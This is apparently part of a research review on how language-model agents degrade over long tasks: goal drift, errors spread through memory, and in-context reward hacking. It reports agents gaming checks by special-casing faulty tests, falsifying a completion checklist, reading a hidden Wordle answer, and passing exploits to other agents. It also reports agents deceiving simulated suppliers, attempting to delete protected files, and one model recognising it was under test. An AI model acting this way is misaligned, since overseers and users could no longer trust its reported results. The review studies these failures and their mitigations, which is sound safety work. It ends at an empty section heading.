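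### Self-conditioning

This decline might be due to the longer context, or to the model's earlier errors making further errors more likely. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlled what share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. An answer counted as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so old errors did not automatically produce new ones.

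Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when the whole history was correct, so length alone reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3, were largely unaffected by length and almost perfect after a correct history, but they still became less accurate as the history contained more errors.

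Training on text prediction could produce this behaviour, because a text with many errors is likely to contain more. The researchers also found self-conditioning in more realistic settings, on three agent benchmarks that cover household tasks, general assistance and online shopping.

Self-conditioning can affect an agent's error rate only after its first error, because until then the history contains none. If an agent has an error rate of 1 per cent until its first error and 5 per cent afterwards, it has a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 steps without an error, the same as if the rate had stayed at 1 per cent. But the expected number of errors rises from 1 to about 2.5. This increase matters most in work where someone can repair a single error but not a series.

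Reasoning models did much better. The accuracy of Qwen3 models in thinking mode stayed the same at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking models without reasoning training to reason step by step did not have the same effect. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may train a model to produce the right answer instead of a likely continuation. Another possible reason is that the software removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasoned afresh on each turn.

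Reasoning also let models do more in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80 per cent accuracy, while Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. DeepSeek-V3 without written reasoning could add no more than six.

Removing older turns from the history reduced self-conditioning in models without reasoning, while asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem. In the running-total task, the model loses nothing when older turns are removed, because it needs only the last total and the new word. But on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Sol scored much higher when the harness kept its earlier reasoning and used compaction. A summary can also preserve an error. If it contains a wrong total, the agent will continue from that total without the earlier steps to check it against.

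### Errors that persist and errors that multiply

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) scored several parts of a task separately, because a single accuracy figure does not show which part is failing. Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, processed a ledger of 400 records in each of 20 runs. The model had to number each record, copy its code and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, the model had to report a duplicate instead.

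The model never misnumbered a record, and its rate of copying and addition errors stayed at about 0.4 to 0.5 per cent, but it got worse at recognising duplicates. Up to the first duplicate error in each run, the rate of these errors was 0.19 per cent per step before step 200 and 1.1 per cent after it. The model did not miss more of the duplicates from 5 or 40 steps earlier, and the later errors were mainly missed duplicates from 150 or 300 steps earlier and new codes reported as duplicates.

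Serval then changed one of the model's own answers by adding 10 to the record number. In all 20 runs, the model continued counting from the wrong number. It still added one correctly each time, so the single error persisted, whereas self-conditioning produces additional errors. When the software put the true count before every later message, all 20 runs returned to the correct number within two steps.

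Extra text could also disrupt the counting. The table shows the effect of inserting text before each message in 20 runs of 200 steps.

| Inserted text | Runs with a counting error |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Irrelevant text | 15 |
| Irrelevant text and the true count | 0 |
| Irrelevant text and a neutral sentence as long as the reminder | 19 |

A single reminder after the first error was less reliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, eight then kept a correct count for at least five steps, but four of those eight later went wrong again. Software can easily supply a step count before every message, but the true state of something like a customer's complaint is much harder to supply, because the harness may have only the agent's own notes about it. This experiment also used one small model and a very simple counter, so the error rates may not apply to larger models.

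### Goal drift under pressure

An agent can also carry out every step competently while moving away from its assigned goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured this goal drift in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* by having models manage a fictional company's investments. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context, told the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each step represented three months, and the agent received new prices and could buy and sell stocks.

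The stocks formed two groups, so the agent could not serve both goals at once. News articles and emails from employees and investors argued for the opposite goal but never directly told the agent to change. The drift score compares an agent under this pressure with the same agent without it:

$$GD = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e).$$

Here $\phi_b$ is the share of the available money that the agent invests according to its goal when it is not under pressure, and $\phi_e$ is the share when it is. If the share falls from 80 to 60 per cent, the score is 0.2.

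When the system prompt simply told the agent to maximise profit, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9 after 30 steps, while Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6. With the goal of minimising emissions, all four models scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Drift almost disappeared when the prompt called the goal the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the other completely.

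The higher scores may partly reflect a reasonable reading of a vague instruction. An employee told to maximise profit might still take an investor's concern about polluted groundwater into account. Goal drift in this sense means departing from the instructions, and doing so is not always a mistake.

In another test, the agent first pursued profit as a temporary step, then had to return to its main goal of reducing emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never invested new money against its main goal in 240 runs, even after 64 steps of pursuing profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Models failed to sell stocks they already had more often than they bought the wrong new ones.

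Arike and colleagues tested why a longer first phase caused more drift. They replaced that phase with one long message that repeated a single token, and drift mostly fell to much lower levels, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's own past actions with random text, drift increased with the number of such examples. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their past behaviour, but most correlations between this test and the original drift were not statistically significant.

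### Drift from another agent's history

Newer models resist the same pressure much better, but they can still adopt the drift of an earlier agent. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found that every model they tested except GPT-4o mini showed almost no drift over 30 steps. They then had the newer models continue for ten steps from a history in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. A model could inherit drift in a similar way when a company replaces a cheap model with a better one mid-task.

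Their score depends on what the agent owns at a given time:

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{B_{\text{goal}} - B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}}.$$

$B_{\text{goal}}$ is the amount invested in stocks that fit the goal, $B_{\text{other}}$ is the amount invested in stocks that do not, and $B_{\text{total}}$ is the whole budget. An agent with 70 per cent of its budget in stocks that fit the goal and 30 per cent in stocks that do not has a score of 0.3.

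The table summarises three tests. In the first, GPT-4o mini had drifted under pressure. In the second, it had pursued a temporary goal for 32 steps and then kept pursuing it for ten more after it should have switched back. In the third, each model had its own history, and the researchers reversed the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps.

| Model | After drift under pressure | After a 32-step temporary goal | After its own history with the goal reversed |
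|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Recovered | Recovered | Switched |
| GPT-5-mini | Recovered | Not consistently | Switched |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | Saw the right goal but pursued it poorly | Not consistently | Switched |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | Drifted further | Not consistently | Switched |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | Saw the right goal but pursued it poorly | Not consistently | Mostly switched |
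| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | Some drift | Not consistently | Did not switch |
| Qwen3-235B | Drifted further | Not consistently | Did not switch |

Reasoning helped in the first test but did not make the models immune to past errors the way it had in the running-total task. One likely reason is that these errors had lasting effects. To recover, an agent had to sell stocks that GPT-4o mini had bought and also make good decisions from then on. In the second test, most models invested new money correctly but did not sell enough of the old stocks. The researchers count this as drift because the prompt told the agents to use the whole budget.

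Clearer instructions helped some models recover from goal drift. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt stated that the budget included the stocks it already held. But how closely a model generally followed the system prompt did not predict whether it would recover. When a user message directly contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than the Claude and Gemini models did, yet it was among the most likely to inherit drift.

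The results also depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, the agent's assigned goal was to treat insured patients before uninsured ones, while staff messages and deaths gave it reasons to treat the sickest first. After a history of drift under pressure, only Qwen3-235B still drifted notably. Menon and colleagues think this may be because sorting a queue is simpler than managing investments. Low drift in this setting does not show good judgement, because following the assigned goal means treating insured patients before sicker uninsured ones.

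### A simulated year in business

Small errors have much more time to accumulate when an agent runs a business for a year. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine. It finds suppliers, orders goods, sets prices and deals with complaints, and its score is its bank balance after a simulated year. According to Epoch AI, a run can involve many millions of tokens.

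The table combines the leaderboard with Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which reports results for three newer models. The figures are averages of five or six runs, rounded to the nearest $100.

| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
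| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |

These agents made a substantial profit, so their errors did not usually build up enough to ruin the business. They still earned far less than the $63,000 or so that Andon Labs estimates a good strategy could earn.

An agent can end with a low balance without losing track of its goal. Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The model recognised the test and recalled details from a paper about it. It suspected that suppliers and complaints were traps, so it placed only small orders and missed wholesale prices. A high balance can come partly from misconduct, since GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 all deceived suppliers.

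In December 2026, Andon Labs published *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which agents start real businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon ran five businesses each, and that all 15 lost money in the first 77 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing and lost the least, an average of $89 per business. Three days is too short to test for drift, and many sound businesses would also lose money in that time.

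### How agents store and retrieve memories

So far, each agent worked from the history of a single task. Many agents also have an external memory, a collection of records that software keeps between tasks. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, describe the agent's choice of action as

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid I, o_t, m_t), \qquad m_t = \text{Retrieve}(M, o_t),$$

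where $I$ stands for the standing instructions, $o_t$ for the current observation and $M$ for the whole memory. The model sees only $m_t$, the part that the software retrieves. Memories can be complete records of past attempts, corrected versions of single attempts, or general rules that a model derives from many attempts.

A typical system works as follows:

1. The software turns the new task into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
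2. It compares this list with those of earlier tasks and retrieves the most similar records.
3. It inserts these records into the prompt as examples, and the agent carries out the task.
4. It decides whether to save the new task and the agent's solution.

A common measure of similarity in the second step is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings $u$ and $v$,

$$\text{sim}(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

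Similarity between tasks does not show whether the earlier solution was correct, so a failed attempt at nearly the same task can rank above a successful attempt at a less similar one.

### Agents that repeat what they retrieve

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents that mostly ran on GPT-4o mini. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on a computer network. The more similar a new task was to the past task an agent retrieved from memory, the more similar its output was to the output stored with that past task, a pattern the researchers call experience-following.

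This correlation alone does not prove that the agents copied their memories, because similar tasks often have similar correct answers. The researchers got better evidence by running the driving agent with the same retrieved tasks but replacing its stored solutions with correct ones. Performance differed almost immediately, so errors in the stored solutions were affecting new decisions. When the agent saved all its solutions, the gap grew over time, because each new error could become an example for later tasks.

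The table shows the share of tasks that each agent completed successfully under different rules for its memory.

| Memory | Hospital records (%) | Driving (%) | Network attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed starting examples | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Save everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Save what a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| The same, with deletion of unhelpful records | 32.0 | 34.0 | 53.1 |
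| Save what passes a check against the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
| The same, with deletion of unhelpful records | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 |

Saving every solution to the memory worked worse than adding none. Saving only solutions that matched the correct answer worked best, but an agent in ordinary use rarely has that answer. Program tests or a customer's confirmation could sometimes replace this check.

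The deletion rule removed a record if tasks that had used it tended to go badly. It helped when the software could judge results reliably, but it did harm in two of the three cases when another language model was the judge. This was probably because the judge sometimes rejected good solutions, so the software deleted useful records.

Deleting records can also save space with little loss of accuracy. When the software used the reliable check and also deleted rarely retrieved records, the hospital agent's memory shrank from 1,012 records to 248, and the agent's accuracy was 42.9 per cent.

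### Errors that return through summaries

Summaries are shorter than full records and can apply to more tasks, but a mistaken summary can also influence tasks unlike any of the records. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how such a mistake could return after someone deletes it. Suppose an agent that does household tasks follows a rule to search every cupboard for the microwave, and the software saves a record of each search. If someone later deletes the rule, a model that summarises the saved records may write it again.

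The researchers call this error reproduction and divide its probability into three parts:

$$P = q\,\alpha\,\eta.$$

$q$ is the probability that a new summary uses records made while a faulty rule was in the agent's context. $\alpha$ is the probability that such a summary is faulty, and $\eta$ is the probability that the software saves a faulty summary of this kind. With values of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.9, about 11 per cent of new summaries would use such records, be faulty and be saved to memory. Deleting affected records lowers $q$, and checking summaries before saving them lowers $\eta$.

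The evidence that this happens is indirect, since the researchers did not delete faulty rules and test whether they came back. They marked a rule as harmful if the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tasks where it used the rule than on tasks where it did not. In most of the six settings, rules derived from records with a harmful predecessor were more often harmful, by up to 55 percentage points. But difficult tasks could produce the same pattern, because their success rates would be low whatever rules the agent used.

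The same work provides stronger evidence about a possible remedy. Its system, Anti-Persistence, saves full records and their outcomes. For each new task, a rule similar to UCB chooses whether to show relevant records directly or have a model write one of several kinds of advice based on them. The system deletes any advice after the task. The table compares this with a version that saves the advice for later tasks.

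| Model and test | Success when advice is deleted (%) | Success when advice is saved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, household tasks | 54.7 | 26.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout, online shopping | 46.3 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household tasks | 96.0 | 92.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, online shopping | 54.0 | 47.3 |

Old errors can still affect the agent after the advice is deleted, because the saved records show what it did when it followed bad advice. Across nine combinations of models and tests, Anti-Persistence had an average success rate of 59.9 per cent, compared with 53.5 per cent for agents that saved only full records, 49.0 per cent for those that saved only summaries, and about 41 per cent for those without memory.

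Saving full records therefore helped in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, although saving everything had done harm in those by Xiong and colleagues. But Xiong and colleagues compared a growing memory with a fixed set of good examples, while Wang and colleagues compared it with no memory. Wang and colleagues' records also stated whether each attempt had succeeded, so the model had a chance to discount failures.

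Deleting all advice also removes correct rules, which can be very useful. On 30 tasks involving everyday apps, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 23 per cent of the time without stored rules, 40 per cent with correct ones and 20 per cent with faulty ones. Screening rules before saving them can keep some of this benefit. In online shopping, the success rate of an agent that saved summaries rose from 38.7 to 46.0 per cent when GPT-5.5 judged each new rule before it was saved. But Anti-Persistence's success rate fell from 56.0 to 44.0 per cent when the researchers added the approved rules to it.

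## Exploiting flawed feedback during a task

The tests and judges that decide which solutions an agent keeps in memory can be wrong, as can any other score the agent works towards. If a score is flawed, the agent may be able to raise it without doing the task, or by doing the task worse. Researchers call this reward hacking. They first studied it in models whose weights change during training, but it can also happen within a single task while the weights stay fixed.

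### When a score can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ be the expected score of a policy $\pi$, and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ its expected value by the standard people actually care about. The two are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

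An agent that moves from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ improves its score and makes the result worse.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 point to the owner. If the score counts only the attic, the robot scores 1 for cleaning the attic alone and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the latter. If the score counts the attic and the bedroom, no change in which rooms the robot cleans can raise the score and leave the owner worse off.

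This second score stops being safe if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic 10 per cent of the time and otherwise does nothing has an expected score of 0.1, while one that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0. The first robot scores higher, but it gives the owner an average of 0.1 points, compared with 1 from the second. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that if every random policy is possible, a score is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same value. Their proof shows that a harmful policy exists, but does not establish that an agent will find it.

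An agent's policy depends on its context as well as its weights, so feedback in the context alone can change it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three ways to raise a flawed score: changing the weights, picking the best of several outputs, and revising the prompt. Picking the best of $n$ outputs can shift the output distribution from the original by a KL divergence of at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. Limiting a prompt's length gives no comparable guarantee, because a single line can change a model's behaviour a great deal. In one production system Wahi describes, a revised prompt raised the share of explanations that a judge approved from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent by imitating the judge's vocabulary, but the system became no more precise at its real task of identifying defects.

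### Revising an output or a plan

*Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes how feedback loops can lead an agent to exploit a flawed objective during a task, either by repeatedly rewriting its work (output refinement) or by changing its plan (policy refinement). *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2024 study found that GPT-4 wrote more toxic tweets as it tried to make them more engaging, and that a GPT-3.5 agent tried to delete protected files to complete its task.

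Wan and colleagues repeated both kinds of experiment. For output refinement, models rewrote tweets over several rounds to increase engagement, which GPT-3.5 estimated in place of real readers. Toxicity tended to rise in 76 per cent of GPT-4's runs and 55 per cent of GPT-3.5's. Since random changes would produce a rise in about half of runs, the effect is clear for GPT-4 and small for GPT-3.5.

For policy refinement, agents used simulated tools, and GPT-4 judged whether they had acted unsafely. GPT-3.5 agents acted unsafely in 32 per cent of cases, GPT-4 agents in 22 per cent and Llama 3.1 405B agents in 33 per cent. In a separate test, tool failures seemed to make GPT-3.5 less careful. It acted unsafely in 10 per cent of runs when no tool failed and in 32 per cent when up to two tool calls could fail. When up to three could fail, the rate fell to 8 per cent, perhaps because the agent gave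 up sooner. GPT-4's rate did not rise with the number of failures.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's grades with human grades. One copy of a model revised college application essays and another copy graded them, both using the same written criteria. After five revisions, people with a background in the humanities graded the essays by those criteria too. With GPT-3.5, the model's grades rose well above the human grades, which fell in the last round. The human graders saw continuing improvement only in grammar and punctuation.

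This effect depended on the history in the judge's context. When another copy of the judge saw each essay on its own, its grades stayed close to the human ones. The gap between the judge's grades and the human grades was not statistically significant when the author and judge saw different numbers of past rounds. The gap was smaller with GPT-4, and the human grades of its later essays rose.

McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, found the opposite relationship with capability, with more capable models exploiting the flawed reward sooner and more often. In their main task, the agent could get a high reward only by editing a checklist to falsely mark important research work as complete. After each low reward, a prompt asked the model to reflect on how it could do better, and the model tried again with the earlier attempts in its context. GPT-4o mini never falsified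 the checklist in 10,000 independent attempts, but did so in 2 per cent of runs with reflection. For the other three models, the rate rose from almost zero to as much as 97 per cent.

The two studies may disagree about capability because they involve different kinds of failure. The essay judge made an error that a better model is less likely to make, while the agent in the checklist study had to discover a strategy. The 97 per cent figure counts every run in which any attempt succeeded, on a task with no honest way to succeed, so it does not measure how often a model would cheat in ordinary work.

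### Coding agents and wrong tests

Coding agents get much of their feedback from tests, and some tests are wrong. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) created wrong tests by swapping the expected outputs of two correct ones. After each attempt at a program, a model saw one test that the program had failed, possibly a wrong one, and could revise the program. The researchers used correct tests that the model never saw to measure whether the program worked.

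When some of the tests were wrong, all six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved fewer problems after revising their programs than before. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept getting worse over the rounds, although it kept improving when all the tests were correct. GPT-5 often changed its program to fit a wrong test and changed it back after seeing a correct one.

Chen and colleagues call this in-context reward hacking, but much of it may be misplaced trust in the test. For most models, 40 to 70 per cent of the errors came from programs that solved a different problem from the one described. A model could write such a program because it treats the test as correct and reinterprets the problem to match. Code that recognises one test input and returns the expected answer is a clearer case of exploitation, but was relatively rare in most models.

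That clearer kind of exploitation was common in one newer model when no honest solution could pass. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) gave coding agents problems in which one test required a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 90 such problems, always by adding a special case for the faulty test, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 90 and Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 60. None passed any problem whose tests contradicted each other, which a single special case cannot satisfy.

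Repeated failure does not seem to have driven these agents to cheat. In 16 of 55 cases, the agent wrote the special case into its first program, before running any test. The other 39 cases came after at least one failed test run, but the number of consecutive failures did not distinguish agents that cheated from those that did not. Ghosh planned this analysis only after the experiment, so it is less reliable than the cheating rates. It suggests that many agents found the exploit by reading the tests, not by learning from rewards.

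In other settings, experience mattered more. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes agents that played ten games of Wordle in a row, with the hidden word stored where they could find it. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often played several games before they used the stored word, but after cheating once, they almost always cheated again. Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5 never used it. The earlier cheating was still in the agent's context, so the agent could have been copying it, deliberately choosing what had worked, or both.

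Exploits also occur outside tasks that researchers have made impossible. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports that on hard programming problems, frontier models tend to obtain the answer instead of working it out. In an earlier study included in *SpecBench* (2026), Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues had agents repeatedly optimise code using measured results. The score rose without any improvement on the real task in 73.8 per cent of optimisations on a benchmark of programs for graphics processors, and in 46.8 per cent on a benchmark of algorithm problems. These figures could include ordinary overfitting, where a program suits the test conditions by accident, as well as deliberate exploits.

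### Exploits that spread between agents

An agent can also pick up an exploit from another agent's work. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, used reinforcement learning to produce small models that bypassed the software that tests their programs. They then gave these programs as examples to other models that were solving different problems. They counted a new program as a hack only if it contained a known bypass, passed the ordinary tests and failed a stricter evaluation that blocks such bypasses.

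The table shows how often models hacked after seeing ten examples from one of these small models. The last column covers only problems where the model's first program failed. The model then saw the error report and could try again, and it counts as hacking if any later program hacked.

| Model | Hacked in first program (%) | Hacked during feedback (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9 | 17.9 |
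| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9 | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4 | 44.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4 | 24.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 1.3 |

GPT-5.5 hacked on about a quarter of the problems it had first failed, although its first programs showed little or no sign of hacking. The figures in the last column varied widely between repetitions, by 17 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

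Feedback alone produced almost no hacks of this kind. In a related experiment, a planning agent gave advice to a coding agent, and both could revise their work after each test. Coding agents hacked on at most 1 per cent of problems with an ordinary planner. When the planner had learned to hack, Llama 3.3 70B hacked on 41 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 14 per cent. The models therefore seem to have got the idea from the examples or advice, and failure made some of them more likely to act on it.

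A hack can persist in a chain of agents that each learn from the previous agent's successful programs. If $x_t$ is the share of hacks among the successful programs at step $t$, Hu and colleagues show that, when this share is small,

$$x_{t+1} \approx \mathcal{R}\,x_t, \qquad \mathcal{R} = \frac{k\,\theta_1}{u_0}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of examples each agent sees, $\theta_1$ is the probability that it adopts a hack when exactly one example contains it, and $u_0$ is the probability that it succeeds when no example does. Suppose $k = 5$ and $\theta_1 = 0.04$. If agents solve half of the problems honestly, $\mathcal{R}$ is 0.4 and the hack dies out. If they solve only a tenth, $\mathcal{R}$ is 2 and the share of hacks doubles at each step while it remains small.

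In the experiments, hacks also lasted longer on hard problems, which had fewer honest solutions to dilute them. In one chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, hacks became more common after the original source had left. Code comments justifying the hack also became more frequent and more persuasive.

### Misconduct from harmful examples

Examples can influence a model's behavior beyond the task they come from. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Afonin and colleagues found that harmful examples in the context can have the same effect without changing the weights. They explain it as a conflict between safety training and the model's tendency to follow the context.

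In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested which features of the context matter. They put eight pieces of bad advice about finance or extreme sports in the context of Gemini 3.1 Pro, then asked it 64 questions, most of them about other subjects. About 30 per cent of the new answers were misaligned when the bad advice appeared as earlier answers to users, compared with less than 1 per cent when the same text appeared as documents to consult. Removing all questions related to finance, physical risk, medicine or crime hardly changed the result.

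A direct request to continue in the same style had an even larger effect. It raised the rate from 0 to 68 per cent when the advice was in documents, and from 4 to 52 per cent when it was in a log of an assistant's answers. These increases are harder to interpret as a change of character, because a model that preserved the text's attitude and decision rule, as requested, was following a harmful instruction. The examples without such a request are better evidence that bad conduct can spread by itself.

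The effect also depends on the model. Grok 4.1 showed a smaller gap between examples and documents (11 percentage points for finance), and several other frontier and open-weight models showed no gap.

Some researchers interpret emergent misalignment as the model adopting an evil persona. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute this for fine-tuned models. They found that a fine-tuned model behaved worse on questions that the original model represented as similar to the harmful training data. Prompting a model to act as an evil character produced no such pattern. Their results concern fine-tuning, so they do not settle what happens when the harmful examples are in the context.

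None of these harmful examples involved a score. An agent that has exploited a test might later behave badly in other ways because the exploit is in its context, but these experiments do not examine that.

### Why models might exploit scores they barely use

Exploiting a score seems to require paying attention to it, but Kwon and colleagues found that models did almost as well with reversed rewards as with true ones. One conjecture is that detailed feedback in words can affect a model even when a bare number does not. A score of 0.4 indicates how good an attempt was but not how to change it. A failed test includes an input and the output the test will accept, so a model can pass the test by reading it, without comparing the rewards of different attempts.

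This conjecture fits the special cases that Claude models wrote before running any tests. It also fits the checklist experiment, in which a prompt asked the model to think about how to earn more reward and the files showed what would count as success. But no study here compares the two kinds of feedback directly. An experiment could show one group of agents the failed test and another only the share of tests passed, then count the exploits in each group.

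As with the Game of 24, the counting method could explain some of the conflict. McKee-Reid and colleagues counted a run if any attempt in it gamed the task, so even a weak response to scores could produce a high count.

### Measures against in-context hacking

Several remedies have reduced hacking substantially. The rows below measure different behaviours, so the sizes of the reductions are not directly comparable.

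| Measure | Model | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the agent not to write special cases for tests | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22 of 60 problems | 1 of 60 |
| Telling the agent that the session is recorded | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22 of 60 problems | 6 of 60 |
| Safety rules and a search for safer actions | GPT-4 | 22% of tool tasks | 7% |
| Written rules against hacking | Qwen3.5-27B | 27% of impossible problems | 2% |
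| Changing the model's internal activations | Qwen3.5-27B | 27% of impossible problems | 0% |
| Further training with wrong tests | Qwen3 8B | 855 errors | 85 errors |

Ghosh's one-sentence additions to the prompt did not reduce the number of ordinary problems that Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved. Telling the model that an AI reviewer would read the transcript also cut the number of exploits, to 8. Instructions were less effective during reinforcement learning that rewarded hacking. In the training runs by Hu and colleagues, prohibitions in the system prompt delayed and reduced hacking but did not prevent it.

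The written rules and the changes to activations come from Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text. From labelled examples, the researchers found a direction $v$ in these numbers that is associated with hacking. One of their methods limits how far the activations $h$ can go in that direction:

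$$h \leftarrow h - \max(0,\ v^\top h - \tau)\,v.$$

The method changes nothing when $v^\top h$ is below the threshold $\tau$, which limits side effects on ordinary work. It reduced hacking to 3 per cent or less. Another version, which added a fixed amount of a different learned direction at every step of the model's reasoning, eliminated hacking in the test. The model solved 82 per cent of ordinary problems with this version and 75 per cent without it.

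Both versions require access to the model's internals, which companies do not usually give their customers. Written rules need no such access and did nearly as well. But Meek and colleagues expect rules to become less effective in long tasks, partly because of compaction.

Before acting, the model in Wan and colleagues' system lists possible dangers, then generates, combines and revises several candidate actions. If every candidate breaks the safety rules, the agent stops. In one test with three initial candidates, the system made about five times as many model calls as the ordinary agent. The system's exact benefit is uncertain, because the paper gives GPT-4's remaining rate of unsafe behaviour as 7.0 per cent in one place and 0.7 per cent in another.

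Including wrong tests in training can make a model less likely to follow them. Chen and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning on programming increased Qwen3 8B's hacking errors from 229 to 855, while including wrong tests in the training cut them to 85. After eight revisions, the model trained with wrong tests solved 50.5 per cent of problems with some wrong tests, compared with 41.4 per cent for the version trained only on correct tests. It did slightly worse on a separate set of problems where all the tests were correct, perhaps because it had become too likely to reject feedback.

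The way the harness presents text can also help. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, some prompts included a system message that marked the harmful examples as untrusted evidence. A person checked a sample of the answers to these prompts and found none that were misaligned.

A second agent can check the work before anyone uses it. Hu and colleagues found that such verifiers blocked most hacks, but most of the verifiers let more through when their input showed that the program had passed its tests. The verifiers that stopped nearly every hack also rejected some genuine solutions. Asking the coding agent to review its own program reduced hacking in every model tested, though most still produced some hacks.

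## Judging evidence and instructions in the context

A report of passed tests misled most of those verifiers because they gave it too much weight. Agents face the same problem with everything they read, because their context mixes the operator's instructions, their own past reasoning, tool results and text by strangers in one sequence of tokens. A good decision-maker would weigh each item by its source and stop trusting a description of its situation that observations kept contradicting. Language models do this unreliably. False rewards in the history often make little difference to their work, while a default option can change their choices more than it changes people's.

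Bayes' rule shows how far such a description should outweigh later observations. If $E$ is the evidence, the odds that an agent is dealing with real systems and not a simulation are

$$\frac{P(\text{real}\mid E)}{P(\text{simulated}\mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{simulated})}\times\frac{P(E\mid \text{real})}{P(E\mid \text{simulated})}.$$

Suppose an agent's instructions make it 99 per cent sure that it is in a simulation. It then makes seven independent observations, each twice as likely in the real world as in a simulation. The odds that it is in the real world rise from 1:99 to 128:99, a probability of 56 per cent. An agent that expects a near-perfect simulation would treat each observation as about equally likely either way, and might never change its mind.

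### Cybersecurity tests that reached real systems

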